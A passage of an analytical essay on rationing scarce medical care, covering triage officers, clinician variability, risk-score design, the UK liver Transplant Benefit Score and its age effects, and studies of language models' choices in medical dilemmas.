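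All the physicians also thought that, in an extreme shortage, doctors should be able to withdraw intensive care from one patient to give it to someone with better prospects. Germany outlawed this practice from 2022 until the Constitutional Court's decision of 2025. The interviewees insisted that withdrawal would not mean comparing two patients, because the doctor would ask only whether treatment was still justified for the patient in the bed. But the doctor would be asking because somebody else needed the bed. One civilian physician was more candid, saying that the scales ordinarily tip by themselves when a treatment stops working, whereas in triage doctors lift the beam themselves. Even so, thinking of each patient separately may help a doctor feel loyal to the person whose ventilator she is removing.

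The physicians volunteered and were probably more interested in triage than most of their colleagues. No German hospital withdrew treatment on these grounds during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the interviews show what these doctors would endorse, but they might act differently in practice.

### Separating the two roles

Many American states have tried to keep doctors from having to weigh their own patients against others. Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, searched for official plans from the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico, and found 32 with step-by-step triage instructions. Most of these plans advise that a triage officer or team that isn't treating any of the patients concerned should apply the criteria. The treating doctor can then keep arguing for her patient while the triage officer or team makes the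 comparison.

Part of the purpose is to protect doctors. In February 2020, frontline doctors in northern Italy reported great distress at having to decide at the bedside who would get care. American states and hospitals wanted to relieve clinicians of the moral and possibly legal responsibility for such decisions, and to ensure that similar patients got similar decisions (Heydari, Meyer and Chabris, 2025, *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*).

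The state procedures differ so much that decisions would be similar only within a state. Twenty of the 32 list chronic or severe conditions that affect a patient's access to care. Eleven states exclude patients who have a listed condition, eight give them lower priority, and California uses its list only to break ties. The thresholds also vary widely. Doctors grade heart failure from class I to class IV, and Oklahoma lowers a patient's priority at class II, when ordinary activity causes mild symptoms. New Mexico does so only at class IV, when symptoms are present even at rest. Twenty-one procedures also consider how long a patient would live after leaving hospital. Those that name a period use six months to five years, or ten years for some cancer patients.

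Separate officers don't remove judgement from the process either. Sixteen of the 20 lists let the officer consider unlisted conditions that are equally severe. An officer who has never examined the patient also depends on the treating doctor's report, which a loyal doctor can slant in the patient's favour, much as Oregon's doctors found extra diagnoses. Heydari and colleagues cite evidence from the pandemic's second year that clinicians in places with formal guidelines often still made rationing decisions on the spot, and that bypassing clinicians may be "unworkable".

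### One patient or a thousand

Triage officers, guideline committees and software designers think about patients in groups. If that alone changed people's decisions, a doctor's decision could conflict with a policy even when the doctor and the people who wrote the policy agreed on the facts and the values.

In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that physicians and students made different choices for a single patient than for a group of comparable patients. They wrote two versions of each medical scenario, one about an individual and one about a group. In one scenario, a risky treatment for a blood condition would do more good than harm on average. Students who read about one woman with the condition recommended the treatment more often than students who read about many. In another, physicians were more willing to order an extra test for an individual than for a group. The finding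 seemed to explain why doctors so often depart from guidelines, which are based on studies of groups.

Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, put the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors. In the original experiment, the version about one patient used probabilities and the version about a group used frequencies, so either difference could have affected the answers. The researchers varied the two separately and also tested clearer wording for the answers, which made eight versions. When they took into account how strongly people recommended the treatment, none of the three changes had a significant effect. When they reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the clearer wording recommended treatment more often for the group than for one patient, the reverse of the 1990 result.

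A later experiment, reported in *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?* (DeKay, Hershey and colleagues, 2006), used a subtler task and included doctors. The participants were 58 hospital residents (qualified doctors in specialist training), 13 medical students and 99 undergraduates. They read about a new flu that would infect 600 people in every 1,000. Nine vaccines would reduce that number, but each caused some reactions twice as bad as the flu. Participants ranked ten cards, one for each vaccine and one for no vaccine, either for "your individual patient" or for "your 1000 patients". The researchers looked at where people placed the card for no vaccine.

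It came near the bottom in both cases. Effect size was measured with f², which divides the variation in answers that a factor explains by the variation left over. For the difference between one patient and a thousand, f² was 0.0026, compared with 0.045 in the original blood-condition scenario. Thinking about one patient or many therefore accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation here, and a little over 4 per cent in 1990. An experiment of this size would have detected the original effect only about four times in five, so its result is not decisive alone. But it agrees with the jury study and several others, including one from 1994 in which physicians were no more willing to prescribe a drug to one patient than to recommend it in a guideline.

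The general claim that people decide differently for one patient and for many has therefore not held up. These results don't directly test Redelmeier and Tversky's finding about the extra test, which may still be sound. Presentation may also matter, since participants who ranked vaccines for a thousand patients favored vaccination more when they saw counts of people than when they saw percentages. Some people still expect a difference between one patient and many. Undergraduates who had ranked the cards for one patient predicted that vaccination would look better for a thousand, but the rankings of those who actually considered a thousand showed no such shift.

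DeKay and colleagues offer an explanation that recalls Taurek's argument. People often refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would accept a hundred such bets, because the wins would cover the losses. Medical outcomes are harder to pool because the gains and losses fall on different people. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the net gain is 40 years, but the five who lost years get nothing back. Many people may be unwilling to subtract some patients' losses from others' gains, and so may decide what is right for one patient and apply it to all. The experiments can't confirm this, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone who weighed the outcomes for one patient and multiplied by a thousand would give the same ranking.

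Vaccinating one of these patients did not deprive another, so the experiments tested whether thinking about a group changes a decision, not whether a doctor favours her own patient when someone else will lose out.

### Names and faces

People tend to give more help to a specific, identified person than to an anonymous or statistical one, which psychologists call the identified-victim effect. It is a measured tendency rather than a moral claim like the rule of rescue. The effect is well known but small. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the published experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of only about 0.05, and most of those experiments concerned charity, not medicine.

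In one experiment on kidney allocation, people who decided about individuals were more likely to do the most good than people who decided about groups, even though deciding about individuals might be expected to invite sympathy. Colby, DeWitt and Chapman, in *Grouping Promotes Equality*, showed 470 online volunteers the photographs and first names of 12 patients who needed a transplant. Six kidneys were available, and six of the patients had a high chance of success and six a low chance. Some volunteers gave or refused a kidney to each patient in turn, while others typed in how many kidneys each group of six should get. Of those who went patient by patient, 64 per cent gave every kidney to someone with a high chance of success, compared with 47 per cent of those who allocated to groups.

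Dividing patients into groups seems to prompt people to share kidneys between the groups. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the photographs, names and ages, and when the groups were labelled only with the names of two hospitals. In another experiment with about 1,000 participants, 20 per cent of those who saw the patients in two groups gave personal characteristics as a reason for their choices, compared with 13 per cent of those who did not. One wrote, "I considered their race, sex and appearance." Those who gave such reasons were less likely to send all the kidneys where they would work best. Colby and colleagues suspect that the reasons were rationalisations, because people still shared the kidneys when they knew nothing personal about the patients.

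The participants were lay people, and transplant doctors might choose differently. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a committee dividing organs among categories of patients will do more good than someone who considers patients individually.

### How much clinicians differ

In early 2021, Heydari and colleagues asked 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians from one American health system to choose which of two hypothetical COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator. Both patients would die without it. The clinicians read that a computer algorithm had given one patient a 25 per cent chance of survival and 11 more years of life if they survived. It had given the other a 21 per cent chance and 15 more years. Of the clinicians, 63 per cent chose the patient with the better chance of survival and 37 per cent chose the one who would live longer.

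Other clinicians saw the same two patients and a third, who had a 16 per cent chance of survival and would live 13 years. He was worse on both counts than the patient who would live 15 years, and almost nobody chose him. But adding him raised the share of clinicians who chose the 15-year patient from 37 to 45 per cent. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, in which an option looks better beside one that it is clearly better than. Lay people also showed the effect in a scenario about ventilators, but not in a similar one about the drug remdesivir.

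The clinicians then chose the policy they thought a hospital should adopt. About a quarter preferred a policy that combined survival, life expectancy and youth. Another quarter would leave the decision to the treating doctors, 23 per cent would multiply the chance of survival by life expectancy, and 14 per cent would consider the chance of survival alone. They also split almost evenly on whether a patient's unhealthy habits should count, with 46 per cent in favour. The German physicians had said that social criteria should never decide, so clinicians disagree about which criteria are acceptable.

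Three of the policies determined which patient to choose, and 44 per cent of the clinicians who favoured one of these had chosen a different patient. Errors in arithmetic may explain some of these mismatches. The patient with the better chance of surviving could expect 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 years, and the other 0.21 × 15 = 3.15, yet more than half of the clinicians who favoured multiplying chance of survival by years had picked the first. But even among clinicians whose policy needed no calculation, 27 per cent went against it. Heydari and colleagues take this as support for rules fixed in advance and applied by someone independent. A more charitable reading is that some clinicians discovered, when they had to choose between two people, that their favourite policy left out something they cared about.

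Later studies don't always confirm laboratory findings about doctors, as the experiments on individuals and groups show. In another case, earlier research found that doctors who are offered several alternatives tend to keep the existing treatment. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomised trial, found instead that several suitable alternatives made doctors more likely to change it.

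Clinicians also differ in real triage. In 2023 Dana Sax and colleagues compared the urgency that nurses assigned in 5.3 million emergency visits in California with the care the patients went on to need. The nurses had overestimated the urgency of 29 per cent of the visits and underestimated it in 3 per cent. Black patients were almost a fifth more likely than white patients to have their urgency underestimated. Fatigue may also matter. In a 2016 study by Aran, paediatric residents made riskier medical decisions after a 24-hour shift without sleep. Riskier decisions are not always worse, but a doctor's lack of sleep is not a medical reason to take more risk with a patient.

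Differences in admission to intensive care are harder to interpret. Ariane Boumendil and colleagues followed 2,646 patients over 80 who came to the emergency departments of 15 hospitals in and around Paris. Doctors at one hospital judged 5.6 per cent of their patients in the study suitable for intensive care, while doctors at another judged 38.8 per cent suitable. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' recorded characteristics. It could be read as error, because a patient's chance of a bed should not depend on which hospital they are taken to.

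A clinician could answer that records leave out a great deal, including what a patient wants and how quickly he is getting worse. One of the German physicians said that every patient needs an individual prognosis, and the American procedures allow for this by letting officers go beyond their lists. Unrecorded details are a good explanation of why two doctors in one hospital might treat two 85-year-olds differently, but a much poorer one of a sevenfold difference between hospitals, because they should largely even out over hundreds of patients. Local custom and the supply of beds are more likely causes of that difference.

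However, hospitals that found more of their patients suitable had no fewer deaths after six months. A French trial led by Bertrand Guidet, published in 2017, then tested something close to a rule in 24 hospitals, with about 3,000 critically ill patients aged 75 or over. Half the hospitals followed a programme of systematically admitting such patients to intensive care, and they admitted 61 per cent of them. The others left the decision to their doctors as usual and admitted 34 per cent. Deaths within six months were no lower under the programme, even though doctors in the other hospitals had turned away about two-thirds of these patients, for reasons that probably varied from one doctor to the next. The programme also filled beds that other patients would have needed in a full unit.

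## How does an algorithm come to trade one patient against another?

A scoring program gives identical patients identical scores, whereas two doctors can disagree about the same patient, and a tired doctor may disagree with her own judgement of the day before. That consistency helps patients only if the score measures the right thing, which depends on choices that look technical. A developer picks the outcome the program predicts and the score used to rank patients. Someone sets the risk at which the program recommends action, and the number of beds or nurses limits how many recommendations staff can follow. Each of these affects which patients go without care.

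### What the program predicts

A predictive program learns from past records. Its developers choose one outcome in those records, such as death within 30 days, as the training target. The program finds the combination of age, test results and diagnoses that best predicted this outcome in past patients, then applies it to new ones. It ignores anything that doesn't help to predict the target, however much it matters to patients.

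Medical records often lack what a hospital wants to measure, so developers use a substitute. Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are scarce and should go to those who need them most, but records don't measure need directly. The developers of one widely used commercial program therefore had it predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, reasonably assuming that sicker people would have higher costs.

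In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested that program on the records of almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. So they had to be sicker to reach the same score, even though the program did not use race as an input.

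The researchers then trained new versions of the program on the same records and changed only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14 per cent of those in the top 3 per cent of scores when the program predicted costs, and 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The developer worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

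An ordinary test of accuracy would have missed the problem, because the program predicted costs well. A finance department could have used it to plan next year's budget. The number of chronic conditions a patient has is a better measure of need than costs are, but it is still rough, since mild asthma counts as much as heart failure. It also doesn't show which patients an extra nurse would help most.

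### Where the threshold comes from

Once a program has estimated a patient's risk, someone has to decide how high the risk must be before staff act. Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who needs it and does harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the chance that a patient needs it, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is at least as large as the harm:

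p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p ≥ H / (H + B).

Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, derives a threshold of this form for choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. If the benefit to a patient who needs the treatment (B) is 9 units and the harm to one who doesn't (H) is 1 unit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. Of ten patients who each have a 10 per cent risk, one on average needs the treatment and gains 9 units, while the other nine lose 1 unit each, so the gains and losses balance.

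The 9 can't come from trials alone. They can measure how often a treatment prevents death and how often it damages someone's kidneys, but not how many damaged kidneys are as bad as one death. A panel of doctors might have debated the figure, or a software company might have supplied it as a default. It's also possible that nobody chose it. A ward manager who raises the threshold from 5 to 20 per cent because the nurses are getting too many alerts lowers the implied ratio of B to H from 19 to 4, probably without thinking about the ratio.

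The ratio also varies between patients. Someone who dreads the side effects might put H at 3, which would raise her threshold to 3 / 12 = 0.25. Manski's formula allows for this because it uses each patient's own valuation of the outcomes. A hospital that sets one threshold for everybody treats all its patients as if they valued the outcomes the same way.

### When there are fewer places than patients

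Manski assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. That is realistic for most prescriptions, but it fails when a ward runs out of places. Suppose 30 patients are above the 0.10 threshold, but the ward can treat only 12, and staff choose those at highest risk. The thirteenth patient, whose risk is 0.24, goes untreated. Treatment would have given that patient an expected net gain of 0.24 × 9 − 0.76 × 1 = 1.4 units.

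Treating anyone now deprives the thirteenth patient of those 1.4 units. If V is the value of a place to whichever untreated patient would gain most from it, staff should treat a patient when their risk p ≥ (H + V) / (H + B), which here is 2.4 / 10 = 0.24. A patient with a risk of 0.20 falls below that threshold despite an expected net gain of 1 unit, but would be treated on a quieter day, when V is zero. The threshold depends on who else is ill and how many places the hospital has paid for, and nobody entered it into the program. A manager who hires another nurse therefore also changes which patients get treated.

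Some programs issue 30 alerts regardless of capacity. The order in which staff happen to respond then determines who gets the 12 places.

### Risk or benefit

So far the patients at highest risk have also had the most to gain because B was the same for everyone, but B often differs between patients. Suppose treatment would reduce Patient X's risk of death from 60 to 55 per cent and Patient Y's from 20 to 5 per cent, and only one of them can be treated. A program that ranks by risk would pick X, while one that ranks by benefit would pick Y, whose risk would fall by 15 percentage points instead of 5. Treating a hundred patients like Y would prevent 15 deaths, and treating a hundred like X would prevent 5.

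Both rankings have respectable defenders. Persad and his co-authors rejected "sickest first", but anyone who gives priority to the worst off has a reason to treat X. A developer might choose between the rankings for practical reasons without noticing that the choice is an ethical one. Risk is easier to predict because it requires only one estimate per patient, whereas benefit requires two, one with treatment and one without, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person.

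Even the risk estimate may be misleading, because it reflects how past patients fared with treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely to die. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed a bed.

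### The British liver scheme

The United Kingdom's National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) was deliberately designed to rank most adult patients by benefit. In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking by transplant benefit. The British Liver Trust explains that the health service also considered ranking patients by need, as most countries do, or aiming for the longest survival after a transplant.

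Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. The statisticians then simulated who would have received livers under each goal, using data from patients that had not been used to build either model. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave patients as a group the most years of life.

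The Transplant Benefit Score starts from two survival curves, which show what share of similar patients would still be alive at each date. The area under a curve is the average time those patients would live. NHSBT, as NHS Blood and Transplant is known for short, defines the score as the difference between the two areas over five years:

score = expected days alive in the five years after a transplant with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without one.

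According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The program calculates each score in days to five decimal places, so two patients could in principle be separated by less than a second of predicted life. If their scores still tie, the patient with the lower registration number ranks higher.

The scheme also includes a weighted lottery, rather like Timmermann's. Patients who need a liver because of complications that the score doesn't capture well are on a separate list. For each donor, the program randomly chooses between that list and the main one, with a 10 per cent chance of choosing theirs, roughly their share of new registrations. It ranks the patients on their list by waiting time.

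#### The five-year limit

The score counts only days lived within the first five years. Suppose Priya, who is 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 25 with one, while Tom, who is 65, would live 1 year without it and 12 with it. Over a lifetime, Priya would gain 22 years and Tom 11. Within five years, Priya would gain 5 − 3 = 2 and Tom would gain 5 − 1 = 4, so the liver goes to Tom.

In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 and over had the same median severity of liver disease as those aged 25 to 49, but nearly twice the median score.

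| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the prediction of survival without a transplant. Most patients in both groups come close to five years (about 1,826 days) of survival after a transplant, so the prediction of survival with one hardly separates them. A score meant to balance need against later survival therefore works much like a measure of need, and old age counts heavily as need. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even though their liver disease was too mild to meet the normal minimum for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill to score that high.

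Older people die sooner of many things, so part of the difference is probably real. Attia and colleagues suspect that biases in the waiting-list data and limited follow-up make the predictions less accurate. A longer horizon would also have problems, since a 20-year forecast has to rely on people who had their transplants at least 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. But leaving out the later years treats them as worth nothing in the comparison. People who believe in a fair innings would give Priya priority, and doing so would also fit the scheme's stated aim of gaining life-years.

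The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. NHSBT replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Evidence for the second claim comes from Allen and colleagues, who found that in the scheme's first two years deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. But the same reform replaced regional offers with national ones, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. Total deaths could also fall while prospects got worse for people in their thirties.

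Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. They use the case to argue more broadly that organisations should often avoid making decisions about people by prediction. The case better supports a narrower conclusion about the UK's formula, because the American and Eurotransplant systems also rank patients by formula, and Attia and colleagues found that neither gives priority by age.

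#### Patients with liver cancer

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised the score on different grounds in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They objected that a patient's score could fall if he had liver cancer as well as a failing liver, because the model predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients who didn't have cancer. A tumour doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so the explanation may resemble the one for asthma and pneumonia. Doctors put people with cancer on the list only while their tumours are fairly small, so past patients with cancer were a selected group who may have done better than their test results suggested.

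*Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) explains that American rules give the same priority to every patient whose tumours fall within set limits, so those with more advanced or aggressive cancers more often drop off the waiting list before a liver arrives. It proposes a model that distinguishes these patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* compares patients with and without cancer on one scale of benefit. It acknowledges that doctors have not agreed whether benefit should count at all, and that some are uncomfortable basing treatment on what might happen afterwards.

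#### Revisions since 2022

NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its monitoring report, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was already in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. When NHSBT reviewed the whole scheme in 2025, a group of patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for NHSBT to publish it (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025).

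PSC Support is a charity representing people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. Its *NLOS*, a response that September to the draft report, described the main recommendations. The reviewers wanted a score based on need, including quality of life, that no longer used age as an unadjusted variable. They also recommended extra points for patients whom the score serves badly, an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. The charity complained that NHSBT had still not made some changes agreed more than five years earlier.

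Allocating livers by need instead of benefit might shift priority from Patient Y to Patient X less than it would seem, because the existing score already depends mostly on survival without a transplant. The recommendation on age could have a larger effect on who gets a liver.

Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and that implementation would begin under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Someone named Ian Rowe also co-wrote both critical papers with Attia. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant still said it used the Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to patients.

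### What a 20 per cent risk means for one patient

The British Liver Trust tells patients that the scheme's predictions are a "best guess" from people in similar situations. The same is true of every risk score. If a program gives Nora a 20 per cent risk of dying, that means about 20 in every 100 past patients who shared her recorded characteristics died. Manski makes the same point about "personalised" medicine, which in practice sorts people into smaller groups.

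A patient's estimated risk depends on which characteristics the developers recorded. Imagine 1,000 past patients of Nora's age and with her diagnosis, of whom 200 died. Of the 1,000, 250 were frail, and 110 of those died. A program that ignores frailty will give Nora, who is frail, a risk of 200 / 1,000 = 20 per cent, while one that takes account of it will give her a risk of 110 / 250 = 44 per cent.

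A second developer works from the same 1,000 records but uses kidney function instead of frailty. Suppose 110 of the 250 patients with poor kidneys died, and 90 of the 750 with good kidneys. Nora's kidneys are good, so this program gives her a risk of 90 / 750 = 12 per cent. The two programs are equally accurate on these records. But if one bed is free and the other candidate has a risk of 25 per cent under both programs, the frailty program ranks Nora first and the kidney program ranks her second.

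A program that used both facts would do better than one that used either alone. But developers can't keep adding facts, because each one leaves fewer past patients who match, until none do.

Real models differ in this way too. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients* (2020), Yan Li and colleagues applied 19 prediction methods to the records of 3.6 million patients in England. The methods were about equally good at separating people who would develop cardiovascular disease from those who would not. Yet for patients at about 10 per cent risk according to QRISK3, a calculator British doctors use, a neural network gave risks of roughly 2 to 7 per cent. Some methods mishandled patients who had left the records early and so underestimated their risk, which explains part of the differences but probably not all.

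Manski thinks that an honest answer to a patient's question about her chances may be a range, such as 20 to 40 per cent. A doctor can give her that range, but a program that ranks patients needs a single number for each. If two patients' ranges overlap, their order may depend on little more than which model the hospital bought. The hospital could treat such patients as tied and draw lots, but the liver scheme calculates to five decimal places, which makes ties almost impossible.

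### Clinicians reason from groups too

A doctor who thinks Nora has a one-in-three chance of dying is also relying on other patients. The doctor remembers some of them, has read about others, and probably gives too much weight to recent deaths. This comparison group is smaller than the program's, and nobody can inspect it. Manski reports a consensus among researchers that statistical predictions generally beat clinical judgement, even when clinicians have information that the statistics leave out. So the fact that a program's estimate describes a group is a poor reason to prefer the doctor's.

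But a doctor can notice something that the program has no input for. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that clinicians tend to find too many such exceptions, and that those allowed to overrule a formula often do worse than the formula alone. Even so, if Nora started bleeding ten minutes ago, her doctor has information that a program still using this morning's blood tests lacks.

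A national score also repeats the same mistake at all seven transplant centres. Doctors at those centres would misjudge patients in somewhat different ways, so a patient whom one undervalues may do better with another. Manski argues that a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better should give some similar patients one and some the other, which avoids giving everyone the worse treatment and shows which works. This argument is less attractive for places on a waiting list, where a patient may reasonably object that her chances depend on her address. But using a single formula makes it harder to discover what a different one would have done.

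Britain still has some of this variety. The national score covers livers from donors who died after brain injury, about half the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped go first to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. PSC Support calls those livers a lifeline for some of its members, because local doctors could make up for the disadvantage in the national score. It wants the local arrangement to stay until NHSBT shows that the new system doesn't unfairly disadvantage one group.

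## Which priorities do language models show in medical dilemmas?

The weights in a transplant score are chosen by people, and critics can ask to see them. No one sets a number for how heavily a language model should weigh a patient's wishes against a hospital's budget, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. Four recent studies did this with invented patients, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models choosing between two kidney patients hardly ever flipped a coin, while in another, models left the choice to chance more than 80% of the time.

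### Inferring values from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built a test called VALUEPRISM from 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She might survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want every treatment, but several clinicians think this is disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because the decision depended mainly on medical evidence.

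Each option has a tag for each of the four principles: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Neither the doctors nor the models who took the test saw these tags. Suppose a patient refuses a feeding tube. Respecting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and inserting the tube does the reverse. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives +2 for autonomy, −2 for beneficence and 0 for the other two principles. The method then assumes that these differences (D) determine the choice:

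log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁ × D(autonomy) + w₂ × D(beneficence) + w₃ × D(nonmaleficence) + w₄ × D(justice).

The four w's are the weights of the principles, set to the values that best fit the choices in all 50 cases. If the weights were 0.5 for autonomy and 0.3 for beneficence, the log-odds of respecting the refusal would be 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is a 60 per cent chance. A model that gives the same answer every time it sees a given case can still have modest weights, because it may favour autonomy in one case and beneficence in the next.

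A last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent, which make up the value profile:

share of a principle = exp(w / 0.262) / the sum of the same expression for all four principles.

With weights of 0.2 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice, the profile in this example would be about 50 per cent autonomy, 23 per cent beneficence, 16 per cent nonmaleficence and 11 per cent justice. The researchers chose the constant 0.262 by testing the method on 500 simulated decision-makers whose profiles they knew. This constant makes differences in weight look large, because a principle weighted 0.2 higher than another gets more than twice its share. So a 50 per cent share for autonomy doesn't mean that the decision-maker sides with autonomy half the time.

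Chandak and colleagues gave the test to 25 American physicians, who answered each case once, and to 12 models, which answered each case ten times. Autonomy had the largest share in the physicians' combined profile, at 43.7 per cent. Eight models fell within the range around that profile that contained 95 per cent of the individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6 to 13 per cent.

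The physicians differed so much from one another that a model could easily fall within their range. They were also unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, so other doctors might have a different range. The results also depend on how the cases were tagged. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed on only 59 per cent of the tags. With the new tags, the highest-ranked principle stayed the same for just six of the 12 models, although the models closest to the physicians and furthest from them were largely the same. VALUEPRISM is therefore better evidence of which models resemble this panel than of which principle a model ranks first.

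### Consistent models and divided doctors

The physicians' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. To compare the physicians with the models, Chandak and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 when all the answers to a case are the same and 1 when they divide evenly. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models, so each of those models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

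Even after the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, the ten models they could retest still recommended one in about 99 per cent of responses. Rewording the ethically important phrases changed fewer than 9 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers repeated the original text. Reversing one of those phrases, for example by making the patient want the other treatment, changed 23 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the models respond to values more than to wording. But about three-quarters of the answers stayed the same after a reversal, and the unchanged parts of the case may or may not have justified that.

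These figures compare 25 people with one model that answered repeatedly. A single physician who saw the same case ten times in one afternoon would probably repeat her answer too. It is fairer to compare the differences among physicians with the differences among models, and the study found no significant gap between the two. The average distance between two models' value profiles was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians' profiles.

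Lay people's answers also vary more than a single model's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) took 14 choices between two kidney patients from an earlier experiment with human participants and put them to several models 60 times each. The patients differed in age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. People went against their group's most common choice in 17.3 per cent of responses, while each model went against its own most common choice in between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent. The low figures show that the models repeated their answers, not that they agreed with people.

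When two patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They agreed with people less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient who had fewer. In a second experiment, which varied age, drinking and general health, the two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People tended to put age before drinking, but some would pass over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer.

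A model's priorities can depend on the format of the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave more weight to patients' drinking than to their age when the models' earlier answers were still in the conversation, but more weight to age when each pair of patients was presented separately. A model can therefore give almost perfectly consistent answers in one format and still have the opposite priorities in another.

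Dickerson and colleagues then allowed a coin flip as a third answer to the original 14 choices. People used it in many kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Most models also did not use other ways to avoid choosing, such as answering that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed.

Fine-tuning, which is further training, on human decisions made some small models' choices more like people's. The researchers used 40 choices from each of 132 participants, training four models on the first 30 and testing them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58 per cent of the test choices before fine-tuning and 77 per cent afterwards. A decision tree, a much simpler program, predicted 78 per cent after training on the same data.

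When a coin flip was possible, Qwen 3 14B improved from 45 to 66 per cent. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in over three-quarters of the cases where the person had. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because two people can disagree about the same pair of patients, and the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding.

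### Equal chances and equal shares

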